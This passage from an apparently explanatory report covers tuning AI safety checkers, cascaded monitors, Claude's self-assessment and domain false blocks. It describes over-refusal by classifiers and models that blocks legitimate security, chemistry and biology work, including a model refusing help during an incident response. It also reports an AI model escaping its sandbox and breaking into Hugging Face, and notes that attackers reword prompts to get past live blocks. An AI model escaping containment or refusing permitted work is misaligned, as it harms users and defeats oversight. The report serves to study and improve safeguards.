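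The middle list has the highest F1 on the test set, but when only 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, its F1 is 1.8%, below the short list's 2.5%. F1 also doesn't account for the model behind the checker. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a checker called Jev at a range of thresholds and found the best F1, 0.971, at a threshold of 0.60. The paper cautions that this threshold might not give the fewest harmful answers for an acceptable number of refusals. One reason is that the chatbot refuses some harmful prompts by itself, so catching those doesn't prevent any harmful answers.

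Hu uses the same penalties to choose between checkers. OLMo-2-7B, which rarely flags anything, had the lowest penalty when at most 5% of the content was harmful. When a miss was penalized ten times as heavily as a false alarm, models with fewer misses did better.

### Capping false blocks instead

Many operators can't believably estimate how much harm a miss does, such as one dangerous answer about a virus, or how many annoyed students would be equally bad. They can instead set a cap on the false block rate and choose the setting with the highest catch rate within it. Meng and Zhang recommend this method for tuning their checker's thresholds. With their three lists, a 5% cap would select the short list and a 10% cap the middle one. The long list would need a cap of at least 43%.

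A cap on the false alarm rate works well when the limit is reviewers' time. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a month, 1,000 of which are violations, and a team can review 2,000 flagged answers a month. If the checker catches nearly all the violations, the team has time for about 1,000 false alarms, which corresponds to a cap of about 0.1%. A 5% cap would allow about 50,000 false alarms.

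An operator can also set a cap without knowing the base rate, but the checker's setting then won't adjust when the base rate changes. If an attack raises the share of violations from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the cost rule gives a stricter setting, while a capped checker's setting stays the same. The cost rule is better when the operator can estimate both costs and expects traffic to change. For violations an operator can hardly tolerate, a third option is to set a minimum catch rate and choose the setting that meets it with the fewest false blocks.

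Google's approach in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) falls between the two methods. The paper sets thresholds for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. It chooses each threshold by minimizing a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 5 for misses, 50 for "overtriggering" false alarms and 2 for false alarms on "hard negatives," harmless texts that are difficult to tell from violations. These weights apply to rates, not individual errors. If 1 text in 1,000 is a violation, there are 999 harmless texts for every violation, so a single miss counts about 100 times as much as a single false alarm, even though the false alarm rate has ten times the weight.

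Comparing checkers under a cap can give a very different result from comparing their F1 scores. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier for reviewing logged conversations and compares it with seven other models on 1,479 harmful and 1,716 safe requests, including many borderline ones. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | F1 at its default setting | Caught with at most 5% false flags | Caught with at most 10% false flags |
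|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 46.6% | 87.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 51.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 66.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 76.5% | 66.1% | 74.9% |

DeepSeek's model almost matches Iris Content Guard on F1 and under the 10% cap, but falls 32 points behind under the 5% cap. Ovalle and colleagues explain that models which reason before giving a verdict tend to produce scores very close to 0 or 1. Many of the safe requests they wrongly flag score as high as real violations do, so a threshold strict enough to remove the false flags also removes many correct ones. More reasoning can make this worse. Under the 5% cap, Qwen3.8-27B caught 70.6% of harmful requests at a low reasoning setting and 66.1% at its highest.

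The researchers work for Reflection, which developed Iris Content Guard, wrote the policy it was trained on and built the test, so the overall ranking needs independent confirmation. That concern applies less to the drop in DeepSeek's result between the two caps, because it compares the model with itself.

### Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes

Some checkers offer a few fixed settings instead of a threshold. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a strict and a loose mode that differ only in how they treat texts it labels "controversial." These are texts that may be harmful or harmless depending on context, or that reasonable policies would classify differently. It labels texts "unsafe" if they are harmful in most situations and "safe" if they are harmless in most situations.

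People did not decide which training examples were controversial. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an automatic method:

1. The developers split the training data into two halves.
2. On each half, they trained models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. This produced one model that tended to say "unsafe" and another that tended to say "safe."
3. They used the models trained on each half to label the other half.
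4. Where the two kinds of model disagreed, the example became "controversial."

The label therefore marks texts close to the boundary, where a change in the training mix is enough to reverse the verdict. People may well disagree about many of these texts, but the method doesn't test whether they do.

The table gives F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter version on seven English sets of prompts.

| Test set | Strict | Loose |
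|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The large differences come from the test sets' labelling policies. The people who labelled ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation accepted many borderline prompts that the Aegis labellers would have rejected. The Qwen team suggests that some policies allow borderline prompts because the model may still answer them safely, while others block them before the model can answer. On sets of responses, where the model has already answered, the two modes' averages differ by only about one point.

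The report's headline average for these prompts, 90.0, uses the better mode for each test set. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. The 90.0 is still somewhat informative, because an operator with labelled examples can also pick the better mode. But the competitors each had only one setting, and some might have gained as much from a different threshold on each test set.

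In Ovalle and colleagues' test, which included many borderline requests, strict mode flagged 29.3% of the safe requests and loose mode flagged 5.9%. Strict mode caught about 86% of the harmful requests and loose mode about 50%, as calculated from the reported F1 scores. At these rates, in traffic with 1 harmful request in 1,000, strict mode would be worth using over loose mode only if missing a harmful request were more than about 650 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Ordinary traffic contains fewer borderline requests, so this threshold is probably lower in practice.

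*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) criticizes the choice between two modes as too coarse and presents a checker with an adjustable threshold. It also argues that Qwen3Guard can't have such a threshold because it writes its verdict as text. But Ovalle and colleagues set one by reading the probabilities the model gave to the first token of each label. An operator who runs the model directly can therefore choose settings between strict and loose, or outside that range.

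Setting names like "high" and "low" also need checking. Wang and Li describe high sensitivity as acting on weaker signs of harm, but their example thresholds are 0.3 for "low" and 0.7 for "high," and a threshold of 0.7 flags less than one of 0.3. Testing a few borderline texts will show whether "high" flags more or less than "low."

### Removing claims until the rest is reliable

For factual answers, a checker can remove the doubtful parts instead of blocking the whole text. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. The operator chooses a target, such as 80% of answers containing no wrong claims, and the method works out how strict to be:

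1. Collect answers to a sample of questions, split them into separate claims and label each claim right or wrong.
2. Score each claim. One of their methods generates five more answers to the same question and counts how many contain the claim.
3. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that removes all the wrong claims.
4. Sort the n thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1) × target, rounded up.
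5. In new answers, remove every claim that scores below this threshold and have a model join the remaining claims into readable text.

The guarantee depends on where a new answer's lowest safe threshold ranks among those of the labelled answers. That threshold is unknown, but if the new question comes from the same source as the sample, every rank is equally likely. With 50 labelled answers and a target of 80%, the method uses the 41st-lowest threshold. The chance that this is strict enough for the new answer is 41 in 51, or 80.4%. Higher targets need more labels. With fewer than 99 labelled answers, the only way to guarantee 99% is to remove every claim.

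Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, a model from 2023. About a quarter of its short biographies were free of wrong claims. The method raised that share to about 80% by removing roughly half of the claims. On mathematics problems, it raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 points and removed about 10% of the claims. In a biography of a Canadian journalist, it kept his career but removed his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations. Users of a stricter checker therefore get less detail, even when it never blocks a whole answer.

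At high targets, the checker often removes the entire answer. The method counts an empty answer as correct because it contains no wrong claims. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) shows how much this matters for GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model that searched Wikipedia before answering. The table, calculated from the paper's averages, shows the results per 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

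| Target | Answers with every claim supported | Answers with an unsupported claim | Empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| 80% | 62 | 17 | 21 |
| 90% | 43 | 8 | 49 |
| 95% | 15 | 2 | 83 |

The 80% target halved the number of faulty answers and lost very few good ones. Raising the target from 80% to 95% prevented 15 more faulty answers but lost 47 good ones. At the 95% target, only 89% of the answers users would see were fully supported. The method still meets its target because it counts the 83 empty answers as successes.

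Filtering left fewer answers empty on the other two sets of questions. At the 95% target, at least one claim remained in 36% of GPT-6 Luna's answers on one set and 51% on the other. The exact numbers are uncertain because each set had only 60 questions and the model scored the support for its own claims. However, the pattern matches the results in Rehman and Yeh's earlier *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which used older models and a different search procedure. An operator should ask for the share of empty answers alongside any accuracy guarantee.

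The guarantee also depends on new questions and answers resembling the labelled sample. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set the threshold with claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from other models. Accuracy could then fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some correct claims with plausible false ones. Adding false claims to the labelled sample restored accuracy but left many more answers empty. An airline that changes its chatbot's model should therefore label a new sample and set the threshold again.

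Removing a claim from a chain of reasoning can also make the later claims that depend on it hard to understand, even if they are correct. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by requiring the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

### Moving along the trade-off or improving it

Plotting a checker's catch rate against its false block rate at every threshold gives a curve. Changing the threshold only moves the checker along this curve, and the cost rule and the cap are two ways of choosing a point on it. Correcting overconfident scores makes the right point easier to find but doesn't change the curve. To raise the catch rate and lower the false block rate together, the operator needs a checker with a different curve.

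A strict setting can do worse than a looser one combined with random blocking. Suppose Meng and Zhang had used their middle list and then blocked one third of the prompts it let through at random. On average, this would have caught 22 of the 30 harmful prompts, the same as the long list, while blocking about 11 of the 30 safe ones instead of 13. The extra words on the long list were no better than chance at separating harmful prompts from safe ones.

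Qwen3Guard's development included both a change to the strictness settings and an improvement to the checker itself. The Qwen team trained a smaller, 4-billion-parameter version with and without the controversial label. Average F1 on the seven English prompt sets was 85.8 without the label, and 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode with it. The label gave operators a useful choice, but neither setting was better overall than the single one it replaced. The team then used a larger model to correct mistakes in the training labels, which raised the average by about 0.5 points in strict mode and 1.1 in loose mode. These gains are small, but changing the threshold would not normally improve both modes.

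For the method that removes claims, a better curve means removing fewer correct claims at the same level of accuracy. This depends on how well the scores separate correct claims from incorrect ones. Chen and colleagues found that larger language models did not consistently give better scores. On biographies, a small model trained to judge whether a document supports a claim matched or beat them with less than a hundredth of the computation. If a high target leaves too many answers empty, an operator can therefore try a different scorer before lowering the target.

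## Where to place the checks and what to do with a flagged answer

A checker's errors depend on both its threshold and the text it checks, and how much each error matters depends on what happens after a flag. An operator can check the user's request, the model's answer or both, add another check for doubtful cases, and respond to a flag with something milder than a refusal.

### Checking the request or the answer

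Checking a request before the model responds avoids generating an answer that the operator would never send. But the check can't take the answer into account, so it may flag requests that the model would have handled safely. Models often respond to a worrying request with a refusal or a warning, and a harmless question that sounds dangerous usually gets a harmless answer.

How well a harmful request predicts a harmful answer depends on the model. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends scoring requests and answers separately, and reports results on 1,849 prompts that seek help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a violating answer to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model did so for less than 16%, and the two best for less than 1%. With either of those two, a perfect request check would block more than 100 of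 these prompts for each harmful answer it prevented. Few operators would object to blocking those prompts, but a real request check also blocks honest requests that resemble them.

*Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) presents OutGuard, a checker that evaluates the answers of models that accept images as well as text. It uses the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token (a word or part of a word).

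1. Li and Zhan collected a model's answers to harmless and harmful requests, and five language models voted on whether each answer was harmful. Refusals and warnings counted as safe, whatever the request.
2. They trained a small classifier for each layer. A few phrases can make a long answer harmful, so the classifier learns a weight aᵢ for each token's hidden state hᵢ and judges the weighted sum z = Σ aᵢhᵢ.
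3. They kept the classifiers that best separated harmful answers from safe ones on examples set aside for this purpose. For one model, that left 18 layers.
4. In use, the remaining classifiers vote and the majority decides.

The table shows results for LLaVA 1.6, one of the two models they tested. HiddenDetector and LoD are earlier checkers that judge the request.

| Checker | Harmful answers missed | Safe answers blocked |
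|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetector | 6.3% | 70.6% |
| LoD | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| LoD, retrained on OutGuard's data and labels | 9.5% | 11.2% |
| OutGuard | 5.5% | 7.5% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the labels. Retraining LoD to predict harmful answers removed most of its false blocks but also made it miss more of them. On the other model, Qwen 3.5, retraining cut false blocks from 63.9% to 13.0% and raised misses only from 0% to 0.3%.

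These figures make request checks look worse than they are, because blocking a harmful request counts as an error even when the model would have refused it anyway and the user gets a refusal either way. XSTest's safe prompts are a better measure of how often honest users are wrongly refused. With OutGuard, LLaVA refused 58.4% of them and Qwen 63.2%, compared with 70.8% and 77.6% with the best competing checker for each model. OutGuard's rates are lower but still far too high for a general chatbot. On two datasets not used in its training, OutGuard blocked 21% to 26% of safe answers and missed 2% to 3% of harmful ones.

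OutGuard takes about 0.2 seconds per verdict, and only an operator who runs the model directly can use it. Its formulas use the hidden states of every token in the answer, although Li and Zhan describe it as deciding before the answer is complete. An operator should therefore expect either to hold each answer back until the check finishes or to let users see the start of some answers before withdrawing them.

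### Adding a second check

Checking everything with a model as capable as the chatbot's own can double the running cost, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A cheaper design runs a fast, sensitive check on everything and a slower, more accurate one only on what the fast check flags. Anthropic adopted this design for its classifiers and explains that more false flags are acceptable from the fast check because a flag leads to the second check instead of a refusal.

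Take the invented checker from the report's first table, which catches 95% of violations and blocks 1% of acceptable outputs. Put a fast check in front of it that flags 98% of violations and 10% of acceptable outputs, and block an output only if both checks flag it. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply:

catch rate = 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%

false block rate = 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.1%

The slower check now handles about a tenth of the traffic, and false blocks fall by 90%.

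However, it is optimistic to assume that the two checks make independent errors. The acceptable outputs that a fast check flags tend to look like violations, and these are the ones the slower check is also most likely to flag wrongly. The slower check's false block rate on the outputs it receives can therefore be several times its rate on all traffic. The table shows the effect on a million outputs, 1,000 of which are violations.

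| Setup | Violations caught | False blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower check alone | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Both checks, independent errors | 931 | 999 | 48.2% |
| Both checks, slower one wrongly blocks 5% of the acceptable outputs it receives | 931 | 4,995 | 15.7% |
| Both checks, errors overlap completely | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |

If the slower check wrongly flags every answer that the fast check wrongly flags, the fast check saves computing but prevents no false blocks. An operator can measure how much the two checks' errors overlap by labelling a sample of the answers the fast check flags and running the slower check on that sample. Multiplying the two published error rates will usually underestimate the combined error rate.

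Blocking an output only when both checks flag it also helps attackers, who then need to fool only one check. The operator could instead block an output when either check flags it. If the checks' errors are independent, this would catch 99.9% of violations and block 10.9% of acceptable outputs. Shared errors weaken this design too, because if the slower check catches nothing that the fast one misses, the catch rate stays at 98%.

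### Google's probes and Claude's self-assessment

In Google DeepMind's version for Gemini, a probe scores each request for signs of a cyberattack. The system passes requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model. When about 8% of requests went to Flash, the weighted error was lower than with the probe or Flash alone, and the cost was roughly a fiftieth of using Flash for everything. Sending many more requests to Flash raised the error again.

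The two classifiers have different weaknesses, which probably explains the gain.

| Test set | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security requests wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks hidden in a story missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

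These rates come from labelled test sets. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attacks and the harmless security requests, and the researchers built most of the other attacks with programs or a language model. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the combined system's lead over Flash alone is tentative.

Anthropic has Claude check its own conversations. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra computing because the conversation is still in the model's working memory. The increase is under 2%, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*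 (2026).

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is itself a prompted language model, so the 78% measures how well a cheaper check reproduces the flags of a more expensive one. A violation that both miss doesn't count as a miss, and a correct flag from self-assessment counts as a false positive if the stronger classifier passed the conversation. The 78% therefore can't be compared with the Gemini error rates.

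O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that got Claude to give a harmful answer may also get it to approve that answer. This would be an extreme case of shared errors. Some evidence suggests that self-assessment is weak against determined attackers. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic tested it as a live block, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. According to the article, this is because a live block shows attackers which wording triggered it, so they can keep rewording until something works. Shared errors may also have contributed.

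Anthropic instead uses the flags for later review. Each night, the system groups them by organization, and accounts with several serious flags in a day go to the safety team. In one investigation, this process uncovered more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer.

Grouping also cuts down the many false flags that come with a low base rate. Suppose an account has 20 harmless conversations in a day, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, and errors are independent. The chance of three or more flags is about 1 in 1,000. If the checker catches 78% of harmful conversations, an account with five of them would reach three flags about 93% of the time. The independence assumption is again the weak point, since a security company's harmless conversations may all resemble attacks, which would get its account flagged every day.

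### Choosing a response to a flag

The response to a flag determines what an innocent user loses and how much harm a real violation can still do.

| Response | Loss to an innocent user | Harm a real violation can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Block with a stock reply | The whole answer | None |
| Block and explain why | The answer, but the user can rephrase or appeal | None at first, but attackers learn what to change |
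| Answer in part | The details | Whatever the general information makes possible |
| Rewrite the answer | Little, if the rewrite keeps the useful content | Whatever the check on the new version misses |
| Send to a weaker model | The difference in quality between the models | Whatever the weaker model can help with |
| Send to a person | Time | None, if the reviewer judges correctly |
| Log only | Nothing immediate, apart from some privacy | All of it, until someone acts on the log |

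Every option listed after the stock reply reduces the harm from a false block, but most of them give up some protection in exchange. Logging is an exception when it backs up a live checker, because it also reduces the harm from a missed violation by letting the operator find the account later and close it. Rewriting works best when the checker's feedback identifies the exact error, as the solver's did for some of the refund answers.

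A milder response changes the best threshold too. Suppose, in invented units, that a missed violation costs 990 and refusing a harmless request costs 10. A partial answer costs 4 if the request is harmless, and leaves a tenth of the harm if it isn't. For a request with probability p of being a violation, the expected costs are:

- pass: 990p
- answer in part: 4(1 − p) + 99p
- refuse: 10(1 − p)

If the operator can only pass or refuse, it should refuse above 1%. If it can also give partial answers, it should pass below about 0.4%, answer in part from there to about 5.7%, and refuse above that. The checker then acts on more requests but refuses far fewer.

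### How people rate five kinds of response

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, measured how much the style of a refusal matters to users. They recruited 480 people online and had each rate eight exchanges with chatbots, 3,840 in all. The requests were ambiguous, such as one for classic jokes, and the researchers gave participants a motive for each. For the jokes, the motive might be to compile a light-hearted book or to offend people. GPT-4o had written five responses to each request.

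| Style | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | A short "no" |
| Explained refusal | A "no" with the reason |
| Redirection | A "no" with an offer of related, safer information |
| Partial compliance | General information without usable details, and no mention of declining |
| Full compliance | A complete answer |

Participants rated each response on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration. They liked full compliance best and partial compliance second best of the five styles. Partial compliance cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with direct refusal. Ratings depended mostly on whether the response matched what the participant expected, and the assigned motive made almost no difference. Zheng and colleagues also examined nine language models and found that they mostly refused, either directly or with an explanation, and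 rarely complied in part.

This is good evidence that a flat refusal is a bad response to a false flag. It is weaker evidence for the study's partial answers, which are deliberately vague and hide that something is missing. Participants were playing a role, so a vague answer didn't deprive them of information they needed. A vague answer could leave an airline passenger unaware of a refund they are owed, just as "you may be eligible" can. Participants also preferred full answers when their assigned motive was malicious, so their ratings aren't enough to decide what a checker should allow. An operator could give the general information and add a sentence saying what the answer leaves out. This is closer to redirection, and users might rate it somewhat lower, but they would know to ask elsewhere.

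### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

In the best-known example, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers when a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5 about certain topics, including cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic says they sometimes catch harmless requests because it set them conservatively to release the model quickly.

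According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the reasoning is that Opus 4.8 isn't capable enough to complete the most dangerous requests. In Anthropic's own tests of cyber skills, Fable 5 with its safeguards performed about as well as Opus 4.8. An attacker whose request gets flagged therefore gains little over using the older model, and an innocent user still gets an answer.

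The fallback makes a high flag rate easier to defend. If 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards and 1 session in 1,000 involved real misuse, at least 49 of every 50 flagged sessions would be innocent, and refusing them all would drive many users away. However, *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that developers who use Fable 5 through its API get a refusal unless they turn the fallback on. It also reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw the fallback on about 8% of its tasks, so the average across all sessions may understate the rate for demanding professional work.

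Fable 5 went offline under a US export ban and returned on July 1 with a stricter new classifier that could cause more false positives (Montti, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*). Anthropic then published the categories its cybersecurity classifiers use.

| Category | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, moving stolen data | Block |
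| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known professionals |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, with some false blocks |

Anthropic blocks some harmless and low-risk requests out of caution. It calls these requests a "safety margin" and says it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

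Developers noticed the change quickly, though writers and analysts hardly did. *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026) describes a debugging benchmark on which Fable 5's score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after its return. Only 3 of the 12 tasks reached Fable 5, and the benchmark scored diverted tasks as zero, so most of the drop came from the routing and the scoring. Saxton complains that words such as "vulnerability," "exploit" and even "fix" set off the classifier, which diverted routine code review and defensive work.

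A cleaner measurement came in September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards. In Anthropic's own table, Fable 5.1 scores 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and Anthropic attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards (paddo, 2026, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*). paddo argues that the tasks involved no cyberattacks. If so, false flags caused the whole gap. The same post reports that in Anthropic's attack tests, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. This supports the design, since the attackers never got harmful help from the stronger model, but it also means that the fallback model needs its own safeguards.

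Users can see when Fable 5 hands a request to Opus 4.8. But at launch, Fable 5 also gave less effective answers to requests about developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Ready (2026), who trains models for his own small travel app, objects in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that a developer who gets bad advice can't tell whether the model was confused or a hidden limit applied. Hiding the limit makes the checker harder to probe, but it also makes each false flag more harmful, because the user may act on the weakened answer. Ready cites Anthropic's estimate that the limits affect 0.03% of developers. It isn't possible to tell from complaints how many of those are false flags, since the people affected don't know to complain.

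## Fitting the checker to a subject domain

Operators usually choose a checker's threshold on general traffic, where few people discuss nerve agents or paste in malicious code. These can be ordinary work for a toxicologist or a security analyst, so a topic that is weak evidence of harm in general traffic may be no evidence in theirs. In medical research, for example, Meng and Zhang's longest word list matched 70% of a collection of coronavirus papers.

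An overall false block rate can hide this problem, because each group of users affects it only in proportion to its share of the traffic:

overall rate = (specialist share × specialist rate) + (general share × general rate)

Suppose specialists send 1% of the acceptable requests, and the checker wrongly blocks 20% of theirs and 0.1% of everyone else's. The overall rate of wrongful blocking is then about 0.3%. Many operators would accept that rate without learning that the checker blocks one in five acceptable requests from specialists.

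### From a written list to a trained classifier

Anthropic's work on chemical weapons shows in detail how developers can fit a checker to a subject. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company turned a written list of allowed and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution, into two classifiers:

1. They wrote the forbidden list, which includes acquiring, purifying and scaling up the production of restricted chemicals.
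2. They wrote a longer permitted list. It covers harmless chemistry, such as common medications, fermentation and school laboratory work. It also covers everyday topics, and even harmful requests outside chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because this checker's only job is to stop chemical weapons.
3. A language model without safety training wrote requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. A second model removed any refusals.
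4. Models translated and reworded these texts to add variety, and the developers added harmless conversations that they had bought from contractors.
5. They trained one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. Then they chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false blocks on two general test sets under fixed caps.

The permitted list helped the classifiers catch attacks as well as avoid false blocks. Training on examples generated from it improved their robustness by more than 40%. A classifier trained on few examples of harmless chemistry gives much of it a high score. The developers must then raise the threshold to stay under the cap on false blocks, which lets more attacks through.

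Developers can also use the list to correct the checker. If the checker tends to block certain harmless topics, they can add those topics to the permitted list, generate new examples and retrain. Sharma and colleagues found in early experiments that this reduced false blocks. An operator could do the same with topics from a specialist field, without collecting thousands of real conversations from specialists.

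### Easy and hard chemistry questions

Developers tuned an early prototype mainly to stop attacks, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. After they expanded the permitted list, reset the thresholds and added training data, the chemical-weapons version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The same method, applied to a list that also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, had a false block rate of about 1.74%.

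Sharma and colleagues also ran the chemical-weapons version on chemistry material. MMLU is a set of exam questions, and GPQA is a harder, graduate-level set.

| Material | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|
| Sample of all Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| Users' harmless chemistry conversations | 3.4% |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |

The checker blocked users' chemistry conversations at about nine times the rate for general traffic, and GPQA questions at about 17 times the rate for MMLU questions. Most chemistry conversations are much easier than GPQA, so 26% overestimates the rate for chemists as a group. But someone who asked ten GPQA-style questions in a day could expect two or three blocks.

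How the developers set the thresholds helps explain the result. They capped false blocks on general conversations and on a general set of harmless requests that sound harmful, but not on advanced chemistry, so the search for the best thresholds did not limit false blocks there. An operator can fix this part of the problem by adding a set of harmless specialist requests with its own cap.

Another explanation, from Sharma and colleagues, is that the classifiers lacked the knowledge to judge difficult material. When they compared classifiers of different sizes at the same robustness, the larger ones generally blocked fewer questions from both sets. This supports their view that a better classifier can reduce false blocks without letting more attacks through. But because they fixed robustness at only 20%, the comparison doesn't establish how many GPQA questions a large classifier would block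 at a setting strict enough for real use.

### What later versions achieved

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests four versions of the system. The last one runs a probe on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

| Version | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts |
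|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals for the final version, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures come from different policies, models and samples of traffic. Compared with the previous generation in this table, refusals fell by about a third, and the final version refused slightly more than the two versions before it. Its main advantages are lower cost and better resistance to attack.

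The 0.05% is also an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. If advanced science made up 0.5% of traffic and accounted for all of the blocks, the checker would block one science request in ten. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The larger classifier can overrule some of these flags, but the probe still has a 55% weight in the final score.

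Anthropic has sometimes knowingly accepted a high false block rate in a specialist field. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company expected the safeguards in Claude Fable 5 to block requests from many legitimate biology users and send them to a weaker model. It released the model this way because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and because the safeguards let it offer the model to people in other fields. This decision follows the cost rule, though the false blocks affect almost exclusively one profession.

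Specialists can also trigger a checker without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that its classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, web search results and memory. A biologist who asks for a plain summary of an uploaded paper may get a weaker model because of the paper's contents.

### Security work

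This problem is acute for security teams, because the material they analyse really is malicious. In *The safety penalty*, an article for the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) describes a case from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and the switch delayed its response.

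Bianco points out that Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting such models is its business, while most companies would have had to continue by hand. Attackers can avoid this delay by choosing a model that rarely refuses. The case shows how harmful a false block can be during an attack, but not how often false blocks happen. It's also unclear whether a checker or the model's own training caused the refusal, and an operator can retune only a checker it controls.

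The best measured rates come from Google's comparison of its probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash wrongly flagged fewer ordinary coding requests than the probe did, but about twice as many harmless security requests (14.1% compared with 6.7%). An operator who compared the two on general coding traffic would therefore choose Flash, the worse of the two for a security team.

Bianco recommends that organizations track how often models refuse their work and keep a fallback ready. A log of refusals is most useful if it records the task, the time lost and whether the model or a checker refused. A company can then compare refusals in incident response with refusals in routine work.

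He also suggests using a model that won't refuse. This is more reasonable for a trained security team than for the public, but the team should still limit what the model can do. An agent that analyses malware needs permission to discuss it, but rarely to run it on the company's servers. The team can drop the content checks and keep an exact monitor on tool calls, like the one that Sankar and colleagues built.

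### Changing the policy while the content stays the same

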